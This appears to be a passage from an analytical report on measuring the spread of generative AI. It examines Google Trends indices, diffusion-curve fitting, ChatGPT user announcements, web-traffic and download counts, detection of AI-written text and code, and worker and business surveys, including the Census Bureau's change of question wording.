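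If the 39% figure is right, the distortion in Google Trends was small in 2025 but grows with the adoption that the curve is supposed to measure. About 8% of US households in the data visited ChatGPT in the peak month. If each of them searched 39% less, and had searched as much as everyone else before, total searches would fall by about 3%. The index for any term with an unchanged number of searches would then rise by about 3%. If half of all households cut back by as much, total searches would fall by about 20% and the index for the same term would rise by about 24%.

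Some researchers treat a fall in ordinary searches as a sign of AI use. Ben-Zion and colleagues report that worldwide search interest in kinetic energy fell by 28% and in Newton's laws by 40% between the school years 2022–23 and 2024–25. Views of Wikipedia's pages on physics topics mostly fell too. Page views are absolute counts, so growth in total searches can't explain their decline. Ben-Zion and colleagues argue that students have moved to chatbots, and note that India and Latin America have both high search interest in ChatGPT and steep falls in physics searches.

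The country figures support this only loosely. Average interest in ChatGPT was 60 in India and 24 in the United States, yet searches for Newton's laws fell by 36% in both. Searches for kinetic energy fell by only 18% in India, where interest in ChatGPT was highest, but by 24% in Argentina and 46% in Brazil. Google's AI summaries may also have reduced visits to Wikipedia, because they answer the question on the results page. Falling physics searches are compatible with growing use of chatbots, but they are a poor measure of how fast that use grew.

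A direct measure of use from the same weeks would be a better check. In March and April 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults three times which AI services they had used in the past week. The share that named Claude was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% ten days later and 4.3% in early April. Each survey found only about 50 to 90 Claude users, so the 90% interval around the first figure runs from 2.4% to 3.6%. Surveys of this size could show that use had doubled over a year in which searches fell, but they couldn't confirm a month-to-month change in the search index.

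### Newcomers, regular users and the shape of the curve

If people search for a tool mainly when they first hear of it, the index resembles the number of new adopters in each period, which rises and then falls. If they search each time they want to use it, the index resembles the number of active users. The index does not resemble the S-curve of cumulative adopters in either case.

The invented chatbot from earlier had 2,000 cumulative adopters after five months but only 500 active users. If total searching stays constant, its index would look like this.

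| Month | Cumulative adopters | Index if only newcomers search | Index if every active user searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 67 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 50 | 80 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 17 | 50 |

If only new users search for a tool, searches peak at the inflection point of cumulative adoption, and adding up the index month by month reproduces the cumulative curve up to a constant factor. If every active user searches, searches peak when the number of users leaving begins to exceed the number joining, and the running total has no useful meaning. Real search data mix the two groups in unknown proportions, along with curious news readers, and the mix changes as people install the app.

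Bauckhage and Kersting treated search interest as a flow of new adopters. They collected weekly series from January 2004 to March 2013 for 175 online services, such as Facebook, MySpace and Amazon, in 45 countries and worldwide. They fitted the Bass, shifted Gompertz and Weibull curves, each with two parameters, to every one of the more than 8,000 series. The shifted Gompertz curve is Bemmaor's formula for a single person, applied as if everyone were equally reluctant. In the Weibull curve, the hazard rate rises or falls as a power of the time since launch, regardless of how many people have adopted.

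In a chi-squared test at the 5% level, the shifted Gompertz curve was compatible with 64% of the worldwide search series, the Bass curve with 55% and the Weibull curve with 53%. In most series, interest rose for four to six years and then declined, and the pattern was similar in every region. Amazon was an exception, with interest still rising in most countries.

Bauckhage and Kersting overstate the quality of these fits when they call them accurate and statistically significant. A pass means only that the test didn't reject the curve, and it rejected the Bass curve for 45% of the worldwide series. The test also requires counts, but Google supplies an index with an arbitrary maximum of 100. If the maximum were 1,000, the same curves would produce a test statistic ten times as large and fail far more often. The pass rates can be used to rank the three curves, but not to show that any of them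 is right.

The curve that fitted best, unlike the Bass curve, does not include word of mouth. Its better fit is only weak evidence that people found these services on their own, because Bemmaor's result shows that very similar curves can arise with or without influence between users.

### The forecast of Facebook's collapse

All three curves describe a limited number of people who each adopt once, so the number of new adopters must eventually fall to nearly zero. Fitting these curves to search interest therefore produces a forecast of decline even if the data show no sign of one. Bauckhage and Kersting used a shifted Gompertz curve to predict that search interest in Facebook would halve by 2017. They noted that this was a forecast of relative search interest, not of user numbers.

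Early in 2014, John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler of Princeton University fitted an epidemic model to Google Trends data and predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its users by 2017. Bauckhage and Kersting recount that the forecast caused a brief media frenzy and a mocking reply from Mike Develin, a data scientist at Facebook. Develin applied similar reasoning to Princeton and "predicted" that the university would have no students left by 2021. His point was that searches for a social network don't measure how much people use it.

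Bauckhage and Kersting agreed that such forecasts needed caution but rejected the idea that millions of searches held no information about use. They also noted that Develin had published no data on actual use. That was a fair complaint at the time, but Facebook's user numbers soon settled the dispute. The company reported 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 and 2.13 billion at the end of 2017.

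The move to phones probably explains much of the error, since people who tap an icon don't need to search for "facebook". Bauckhage and Kersting's narrower forecast could have been right about searches even as the number of users grew by more than 70%. In another 2014 study, Bruno Ribeiro used visits recorded by a browser toolbar to predict that attention to Facebook would stay level for years. Ribeiro came closer by measuring use more directly, although people who install such toolbars aren't typical web users.

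### Google Flu Trends

The best-known mistake with search data was Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. An automated procedure selected 45 searches whose frequency had matched official records of flu-like illness. The estimates came out well before the official reports, and at first they were accurate.

Google Flu Trends' estimates, which were based on searches, became less accurate over time. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness reached about twice the official figure. Moon and Barlev attribute part of the problem to healthy people who searched for symptoms because the flu was in the news. Similarly, when investors around the world searched for DeepSeek in January 2025, many of them wanted to know what would happen to their shares, and a formula that converted searches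 into users would have counted them as adopters.

Google's changes to its search page may also have contributed. Hölzl and colleagues point out that since 2008 Google has suggested ways to complete a search, based partly on what other people have searched for. One person's search can therefore prompt another's. In a Bass model fitted to search data, this would raise q, the word-of-mouth coefficient, even if no user had mentioned the tool to anyone.

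Official figures came out a week or two after the flu service's estimates, so everyone could see when the estimates were wrong. Most adoption forecasts lack such a check. AI companies publish user numbers irregularly and change their definitions, so an error in a forecast of AI adoption could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Checking a search curve

The steps below combine the advice of Hölzl and colleagues and of Moon and Barlev with checks for the problems particular to AI tools.

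1. Before downloading anything, write down whether the index is supposed to measure first use, current use or curiosity, and what evidence would show that it doesn't.

2. Compare several versions of the query, such as the plain name, the name with "ai" or "login" added, and Google's topic. Look at the related searches that Google lists for each. If the plain name had searches before the tool existed, subtract that level or choose a narrower query.

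3. Download one continuous window of more than eight months. If it contains zeros, broaden the query or the region. Record the exact query, category, region, dates and day of download.

4. Repeat the download on several days, average the results and report how much they differ. Moon and Barlev consider one download enough for most purposes if it has no zeros, while Hölzl and colleagues recommend several in every case. Extra downloads cost almost nothing, so the stricter rule is the better one. If the downloads show different trends, abandon the series.

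5. Look up the news for each spike. Download the periods before and after a large spike separately, so that rounding doesn't flatten them, and see whether the conclusion changes when the spike is left out.

6. Compare each week with the same week a year earlier, to separate school holidays from a real slowdown.

7. Download a steady everyday term such as "weather" for the same window. If its index climbs too, total searching may be shrinking, and part of the tool's apparent growth is an effect of the division.

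8. Set the index beside a direct measure of use, such as repeated surveys or a company's user counts, for as many dates as possible. Use the early dates to work out how many users correspond to one index point, then test that ratio on the later dates. If the ratio drifts, as it would when people move to an app, don't use the index to forecast users.

9. Fit a curve only to a series that has passed these checks. Fit more than one kind, and include at least one that can level off without falling to zero. If the forecasts differ widely, report the whole range.

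## Counts of users, visits, downloads and AI-written code

The best check on a search index is a count of people using the tool, but these counts also have faults. AI companies count accounts, traffic firms count visits and app stores count installs. Some researchers instead look for signs of AI in published text and code.

### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI announces ChatGPT's weekly users at irregular intervals, usually as a round number with "more than" in front. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, reported 200 million at the end of August 2024, twice as many as the previous November. Search Engine Journal reported 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for early August. The later rows of the table come from OpenAI, from BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) and from The News in Data's *ChatGPT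 reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The last two columns show averages for the period since the previous row.

| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Gain per month (millions) | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | – | – |
| Late August 2024 | 200 | 10 | 7% |
| End of March 2025 | 500 | 42 | 14% |
| Early August 2025 | 700 | 48 | 8% |
| Early November 2025 | 800 | 33 | 4% |
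| Late February 2026 | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Mid-August 2026 | 1,000 | 18 | 2% |
| Late September 2026 | 1,200 | 135 | 13% |
| Early December 2026 | 1,200 | 0 | 0% |

Epoch AI found that ChatGPT gained about 50 million weekly users a month in early 2025. That pace took it from under 400 million in January to nearly 800 million by August. The August announcement suggests that it reached 800 million somewhat later, but the pace agrees with the table. A gain of 50 million is about 12% of 400 million and about 6% of 800 million. The monthly growth rate therefore halved while the gain stayed the same, so both "steady" and "slowing" are accurate descriptions of the growth.

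Such a straight line could have several causes, and one possibility is that it is the middle of an S-curve. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1.2 billion users and a peak gain of 50 million a month gains about 44 million a month at both 400 million and 800 million users. Announced user counts are too rounded to distinguish that from a constant gain.

Steady publicity would also produce fairly constant monthly gains, even if no one influenced anyone else to start. If 5 billion people could use ChatGPT and 1.1% of those who didn't yet use it started each month, the monthly gain would fall only from 51 million to 46 million as the number of users doubled.

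The line could also come from countries starting to use the tool one after another. Suppose each country gains 10 million users in its first month, 30 million in its second and 10 million in its third, and then stops. If one new country joins every month, the world total rises by 50 million a month from the third month on, even though growth in each country follows an S-curve.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. From 600 million users at the end of May 2025, a straight line reaches 1 billion at the end of January 2026 and the logistic curve in March. OpenAI seems to have expected to reach 1 billion around the end of 2025, since PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* describes the milestone as seven months late in July 2026. ChatGPT passed 1 billion in August 2026. The logistic curve was 10% too high then and 7% too low six weeks later.

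The slowdown that Epoch AI suspected in December 2025 was real and lasted about a year. PYMNTS, citing The Information, attributes its start to users' anger over GPT-5 and to stronger competition. According to Epoch AI, monthly users of Google's Gemini grew about 30% between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's grew about 5%. Some of the people missing from ChatGPT's count were probably using another chatbot, so growth in users across all chatbots probably slowed less.

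Percentage growth also rose twice, from 7% to 14% a month around the start of 2025 and from 2% to 13% in the late summer of 2026. Young showed that contagion at constant rates can't do this to cumulative adopters. The equation for active users given earlier extends the result to people who quit at a constant rate and may return. Dividing it by S gives

S′/S = pm/S + (q − p − μ) − (q/m)S,

which falls as S grows. Rounding doesn't explain the first rise. Even if the true figure in August 2024 was 220 million, growth went from about 8% a month to about 12%. Something outside the model must have made people readier to use ChatGPT.

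Publicity was probably part of it. In March 2025, ChatGPT's new image generator became famous for imitating the films of Hayao Miyazaki, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a million people signed up in one hour, according to Fortune (2025). After its 2022 launch, ChatGPT took five days to reach its first million users. The burst isn't visible in the table because the figures are monthly averages.

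### The jump to 1.2 billion

The second rise is harder to interpret. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026. According to the research firm Sacra, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, gave the same number on November 2 and described it as a rise from 1 billion two months earlier. In December, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) still reported about 1.2 billion.

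An analyst who relies on Fry's interview would spread the extra 200 million users over September and October. One who relies on the September announcement would place them within about six weeks and conclude that growth then stopped. OpenAI could also have made the same announcements if growth had been smoother, with ChatGPT at 1.05 billion weekly users in mid-August, 1.2 billion in late September and 1.29 billion in December.

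OpenAI may also have changed what it counts. Its July 31 claim of more than 1 billion "active users" covered all its products and named no period, according to BNN Bloomberg. OpenAI called the September figure "our collective 1.2B weekly users" (The News in Data). But the two main additions were the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects ChatGPT to other applications. Together they had a little over 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (IT之家, 2026). Even if none of those people also used ChatGPT, they would account for less than a fifth of the jump.

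Counts of weekly users can also overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own research, someone with several accounts, devices or browser cookies can be counted more than once. If the average number of duplicates per person stays constant, the curve is too high but keeps its shape. But if more and more people add a work account to a personal one, the curve keeps rising after the number of people has levelled off.

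Subscriber totals have a similar problem. OpenAI reported more than 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026 and more than 100 million in December. Faisal notes that the first figure covered only consumer plans, while the second includes business plans, so the number of paying consumers may not have doubled.

### Estimates by outsiders

Outside firms can at least apply the same method to every product. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google claimed 900 million. Some of the gap may come from people who use Gemini inside other Google products. Sensor Tower estimated 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, while OpenAI's weekly count was probably around 950 million. If both figures are right, about 86% of monthly users used ChatGPT in a given week. That is possible for a tool people rely on, but Sensor Tower may also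 be undercounting.

Market shares are a poor substitute for user numbers. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data reported in Fortune (2026). ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled over the same year, which is consistent with its falling share if the whole market about tripled.

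The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish user numbers every six months, which makes it harder for companies to publish only when the news is good. ChatGPT's search feature had just over 11 million monthly users in the EU in October 2024 and more than 41 million half a year later, as Quinn reports in *ChatGPT Search Inches Toward Strict EU Oversight as Users Surge*. But two figures a year are too few to show the shape of a curve. Some of the growth also reflects wider access, because OpenAI opened the feature to people without an account in February 2025.

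### Website visits

Web traffic firms estimate monthly traffic for almost any website, including those of companies that publish no usage figures. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study, used such estimates to follow the 60 most visited generative AI tools. The data came from Semrush, which estimates visits, visitors and time spent, by country and type of device. It bases these estimates on the recorded clicks of large groups of internet users, tracking code on websites, and server logs.

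Between April 2024 and April 2025, ChatGPT's visits grew by 113%, to 4.5 billion a month. Liu and colleagues split this growth into 42% more visitors and 50% more visits per visitor (1.42 × 1.50 = 2.13). The average visit also lengthened from 7 minutes to 15, so total time on the site grew about 4.6-fold. Growth in the same records therefore ranges from 42% for visitors to more than 350% for total time.

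OpenAI's weekly users grew much faster than the monthly visitors Semrush counted. Weekly users rose from at most about 200 million in April 2024 to 500 million a year later, an increase of at least 150%. People who use only the phone app explain part of the difference, and more regular use could explain much of the rest. If the share of a month's visitors who came in any given week rose from 50% to 80%, then 42% more monthly visitors would mean about 2.3 times as many weekly users.

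The gap remained large afterwards. In Epoch AI's comparison, visits grew about 1.5-fold from November 2024 to November 2025, while weekly users tripled. Visits were flat from September 2025, although weekly users were still growing by about 30 million a month. An analyst with only the visit counts would have concluded that ChatGPT had reached its ceiling.

Web data through April 2025 offer little support for the idea that new countries joined in turn. The number of visitors grew by 43% in high-income countries, 42% in upper-middle-income ones and 37% in lower-middle-income ones, and high-income countries accounted for 60% of new users. By April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones.

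Later figures point the other way. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT's daily users in India grew sevenfold in the year to late 2025, and that India then had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. The two sources cover different months, but Semrush may also undercount use in countries like India, where many people go online mainly by phone, because it includes use inside apps only where it can observe that use.

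Semrush also captures little traffic from search engines other than Google, which makes its figures for China unreliable. A virtual private network can make a user appear to be in another country. Semrush doesn't count people who use a model through another company's software. It also revises old figures when it changes its methods, so series downloaded at different times can't be reliably joined.

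A technical change can also create a false bump in the curve. In May 2024 ChatGPT moved to a new web address, and for a while Semrush counted some visits twice. Liu and colleagues compared April with April to avoid those months. Anyone who fitted a Bass model to the full monthly series would have mistaken the double counting for a burst of adoption.

### Downloads

App stores count installs, and each person installs an app once or a few times. New installs should therefore track the number of new adopters and fall towards zero as the market fills up. In practice, they also include installs by people who already used the website, replaced a phone, or opened the app only once.

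Epoch AI estimates that people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025. Weekly users grew by at most about 600 million in that period, so there were more than three downloads for every weekly user gained. Many downloads therefore didn't add a weekly user, but these totals don't distinguish people who stopped using ChatGPT from people who switched from the website to the app.

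Download estimates also disagree. Dataconomy, citing the data firm Appfigures, reports 46 million new ChatGPT downloads in March 2025, up 28% from February. The total of 1.9 billion works out to an average of almost 160 million a month. Growth later in the year could explain some of the gap, but the two figures are probably based on different definitions of a download.

Download counts for software packages are a worse measure of adoption. Programmers install many AI coding tools, and the libraries that connect their own software to AI models, from public stores such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. These stores count every download, and much of the downloading is automatic because many teams have a server that rebuilds and tests their software from scratch after every change.

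If ten programmers each install an AI library once and their test server reinstalls it 30 times every working day, the library gets about 670 downloads in the first month, 660 of them automatic. If the team then runs its tests twice as often, downloads roughly double while the number of users stays at ten. AI may itself cause such increases. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that Microsoft engineers who took up AI agents merged about 24% more pull requests (packets of proposed changes to code) than they otherwise would have. If every pull request triggers a fresh install, downloads of every package the team uses rise by about a quarter.

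The best-known case of a misleading count is left-pad, a package unrelated to AI whose 11 lines of code add characters to the start of a piece of text. When the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew it in March 2016, software projects around the world stopped building. npm had recorded about 2.5 million downloads of left-pad in the previous month, but hardly anyone had chosen it. npm fetched it automatically whenever someone installed a popular package that depended on it. Downloads of an AI library could grow suddenly in the same way if a popular package adopted it.

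Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to use. A company that moves users from npm to its own installer will see its npm downloads collapse while use grows, and a large firm may keep one internal copy for thousands of programmers. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing downloadable AI models, counts requests for particular files, so a server that fetches a model every time it restarts can add more downloads than a company that downloads it once and serves a million customers. For code editor extensions, one person with two computers may count as two installs, and the number of installs is a poor measure of how often anyone uses the extension.

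### AI-written text

Researchers can estimate AI use from text even when companies don't report their user numbers. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the text in complaints to a US consumer agency, corporate press releases, LinkedIn job advertisements and United Nations press releases AI had written or substantially changed. The data run from January 2022 to September 2024.

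The method estimates the AI-written share of a collection without judging individual documents. As a simplified example, suppose that "meticulous" appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 5% of those written by a chatbot. If it now appears in 1.8% of all sentences, the AI-written share is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 20%. With many words and documents, the errors in estimates from individual words largely cancel out.

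| Collection | Early figure | Second figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% before ChatGPT | 15.3% (August 2023) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Newswire press releases | 2–3% before ChatGPT | 24.3% (December 2023) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| UN press releases | 3.1% (early 2023) | 10.1% (third quarter of 2023) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

The figures from before ChatGPT's release are false positives. In each collection the share stayed low for several months after the release, rose fast during 2023 and then nearly stopped rising. But ChatGPT's weekly users doubled between November 2023 and August 2024, while the share in Newswire's press releases didn't change.

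Liang and colleagues suggest that measured AI use may have levelled off because the writers willing to use AI were already doing so, or because newer models write in ways that are harder to detect. An S-curve also levels off, so they go too far in saying that the pattern departs from traditional diffusion models, which they describe as predicting continuous and gradual growth. The surprise is that measured use levelled off within a year and below a quarter of the text.

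Better models could create a false plateau in the example above. If a new chatbot uses "meticulous" in only 3% of its sentences and the true AI share doubles to 40%, the word appears in 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8% of sentences, the same as before. A method that still assumes 5% would again give an estimate of 20%. Researchers can reduce this error by updating their samples of AI text with each generation of models, but they rarely know which model people used. People who adopt a chatbot's typical words in their own writing would raise the estimate.

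The choice of documents also affects the estimate. AI had modified about 3–4% of all LinkedIn advertisements, but 10–15% of those in some job categories at small firms founded after 2015. Large firms post many more advertisements, so they dominate the full sample. The method also measures text rather than writers, so one organisation that files thousands of complaints could change the curve's shape.

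### AI-written code

Programmers keep dated records of every change to their code, called commits, and many publish them on GitHub. One way to use these records is to train a classifier to recognise AI-written code, as Daniotti and colleagues did to follow AI-assisted coding around the world. They estimated that the AI-written share of new Python functions by programmers in the United States rose from around 5% in 2022 to about 30% at the end of 2024. The share was still growing long after the text curves had flattened. A classifier has the same difficulty with newer models, though, so the true rise may have been steeper.

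Other researchers look for marks that the tools leave. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line to each commit listing itself as co-author, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe how one researcher used that line to find adopters among 16,000 scientists. Robbes and colleagues also searched GitHub projects for settings files and the names that agents give their working copies of the code. *Agentic Much?* uses marks of this kind to detect the bursts of adoption it reports.

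The marks reliably show AI use when present, but a missing mark is weak evidence that no AI was used. A programmer can turn off the co-author line, work in a private project, or paste in code from a chatbot that leaves no mark. If an AI company changed its default setting, the curve would jump or drop overnight even if nobody had changed tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that such studies can't distinguish people who don't use AI from people whose use can't be seen. A settings file can overstate use, because one enthusiast can add it to a project that fifty people share.

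Internal records remove much of this uncertainty. Microsoft knew which of its engineers could use GitHub's Copilot CLI, an agent that works from the command line, and when each one first opened it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could therefore count people who had access but didn't use it. They also distinguished a first try from continued use, which they defined as activity on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

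Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their data on April 29, 2026, because Microsoft announced shortly afterwards that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. In later data, engineers who had to switch would have looked like voluntary new adopters of Copilot CLI.

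## Surveys and business payments

Microsoft could tell engineers who ignored its coding agent from engineers who couldn't get it, because it had a list of everyone. Pollsters do something similar for a whole country by sampling a defined group, such as US employees, and counting both the people who use AI and those who don't.

In a survey of a defined group, such as employees, the share of adopters can't pass 100%, so an analyst can calculate the log-odds of adoption without fitting a model. Fitting a Bass model to sign-ups requires estimating the final number of adopters, m, which early data barely constrain. The true ceiling in a survey may be well below 100%, because chatbots are of little use in some jobs, but Young's contagion test allows for that. The main surveys ask about present use, so their curves show active users rather than cumulative adopters.

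### What adults and workers report

In August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use at work and at home. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* explains that they have repeated it every quarter since. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Employed people answer one question about using generative AI for work and another about using it elsewhere, while everyone else answers a single general question. The questions don't specify a time period, so someone who uses a chatbot twice a year has to decide whether that counts.

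The table combines two of their published series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Quarter | Any use, adults 18–64 | Use for work, employed adults 18–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
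| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

Any use of AI has grown in a nearly straight line, with each of the last four values 9.6 to 9.9 points above the value a year earlier. Quarterly gains vary much more, from 1.4 to 3.9 points. The two largest both came between the first and second quarters, so adoption would have appeared to be speeding up in either spring. This could be a seasonal pattern, but two years are too few to tell.

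As with ChatGPT's weekly users, the straight line could be the middle of an S-curve or the result of steady publicity. Publicity alone would bend the line slightly, because if the same fraction of non-users took up AI each year, the annual gain would have fallen from 9.9 points to about 8.6. Noise in the survey could hide a difference of that size, since the share using AI for work fell by 2.3 points in one quarter of 2024 before recovering.

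Most of the growth in use at work came from more people using AI. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If weekly users work average hours, they used AI during about 15% of their working time at the start and 16% at the end. All these figures rely on people's own estimates of their time.

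### The PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies, measuring each from its first mass-market product, taken to be ChatGPT for generative AI. On this basis, generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did, and faster overall than either the PC or the internet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reaches the same conclusion and puts adoption close to 53% within three years.

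Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reaches a similar conclusion using a longer historical record. It estimates how quickly electricity, telephones, microwaves and other technologies spread through US households. The time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, the trend predicts that a new technology will take about 12 years to reach half of households. In the Real-Time Population Survey, adoption of generative AI among working-age adults passed 50% less than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

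Epoch AI notes that one could start the AI adoption curve in 2020, with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, but that adds only about two years. Comparing individual AI users with households that own older technologies probably understates how fast AI has spread, because one person with a microwave makes the whole household an adopter.

The comparison is even weaker as evidence of why chatbots spread faster than computers did. A family in the 1980s had to buy a computer before anyone at home could use one, while most Americans in 2022 already owned a device that could open ChatGPT for free. Much of the extra speed may come from the PCs, phones and internet connections people had already adopted, so the comparison doesn't show that people recommend chatbots more warmly than they once recommended computers.

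### How often people use it

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page shows how much the shape of an adoption curve depends on how often people must use AI to count as users. Gallup surveys more than 20,000 US employees online each quarter, drawn at random from a panel that it also recruited at random. It asks how often they use AI in their role, with answers ranging from daily to never (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026). The figures below come from Kemp's Gallup reports, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

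| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

In the year to August 2026, the share who use AI at least a few times a year grew by 18%, the share who use it a few times a week by 39%, and the share who use it daily by 60%. The share who use it at least a few times a year rose five points in one quarter of 2025 but only eight over the following year, so its curve seems to have begun to flatten. Daily use rose one or two points every quarter and shows no sign of slowing. The margin of error is about 0.9 points, so a one-point change in a single quarter means little for either measure.

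Some of this is delay, because people usually try a tool before they make a habit of it. Frequent use reached 32% in August 2026. Any use passed that level between 2023 (21%) and spring 2025 (40%). The number of occasional users today might therefore be a better guide to how many people will depend on AI in a few years than the slope of daily use, although some occasional users will never go further.

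Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research asked US adults a similar question and found slower growth than the other surveys. The share who said they used AI tools at least "once or twice a week" was 36.5% in June and July 2025, 37.0% in July and August, and 38.9% in November. Epoch AI called this essentially flat, but a gain of 2.4 points in about five months would amount to nearly six points a year if it continued.

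The same polling partnership found much higher use when it asked about a list of products. About 60% of men and 54% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. Some of them presumably use AI only occasionally and happened to do so that week. Others may have forgotten they used AI until a pollster named a product. Switching from a general question to a list of products would add nearly 20 points to the curve even if the number of users stayed the same.

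### The Census Bureau rewrites its question

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official source on firms' use of AI. The survey is voluntary and covers all US businesses with employees except farms. Its sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, and the Bureau contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, so it contacts each one every twelve weeks.

From September 2023 the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). On November 17, 2025, the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the next figure was 17.3%.

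The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old question was about using AI in production "rather than to carry out simple tasks like drafting emails". The payments company Ramp had criticised the wording because it was unclear to software firms, which don't make goods as factories do, and because it missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the Bureau gave much the same reasons in its notice of the change.

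European data suggest how much the old question missed. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick et al., 2026) reports that only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. The EU's survey also lists eight technologies, while the Bureau asks one general question. If American firms followed the European pattern, about 34% would have reported some use of AI in early 2025. Half that share reported using AI when the Bureau asked its reworded question several months later, so a list like the EU's might raise the American figure again.

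If an analyst joined the two American series without noticing that the questionnaire had changed, the log-odds of adoption would appear to rise by about 0.6 in six weeks, as much as in the whole previous year. The relative hazard rate would then rise sharply, and Young's test would reject contagion.

The series under the old and new wordings don't overlap, so an analyst has to choose how to join them. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits a trend to the answers under the old wording and finds that adoption grew by about 4.4 points a year from August 2024 on. Under the new wording it grew by about 8.3 points a year. If the old question missed a fixed number of firms, the analyst should add seven points to the old figures, and growth nearly doubled. If it missed a fixed proportion, the analyst should multiply them by 1.7, which turns 4.4 points a year into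 7.6, and growth barely changed. The second method seems better, since the narrow and broad measures rise roughly in proportion across European countries, but it is still a guess.

The new series is long enough to study on its own. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists 24 surveys with the same wording. Averaging them in groups of six covers the whole rotating sample once per group and removes much of the noise.

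| Twelve weeks ending | Average share using AI | Gain in points | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | – | – |
| April 19, 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 | 6% |
| July 12, 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 | 10% |
| October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 | 12% |

The percentage growth rate rises, which contagion at constant rates can't produce. This rests on only three gains, but the acceleration is several times larger than the noise left in the averages. Firms must have become readier to use AI during 2026. Better tools, publicity and pressure from competitors are all plausible causes, but the survey can't distinguish between them.

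Short dips in adoption can be misleading, as the data on large firms show. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the old series in which use among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12%, and corporate adoption seemed to have peaked. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later. Under the new wording, use among the same group of firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

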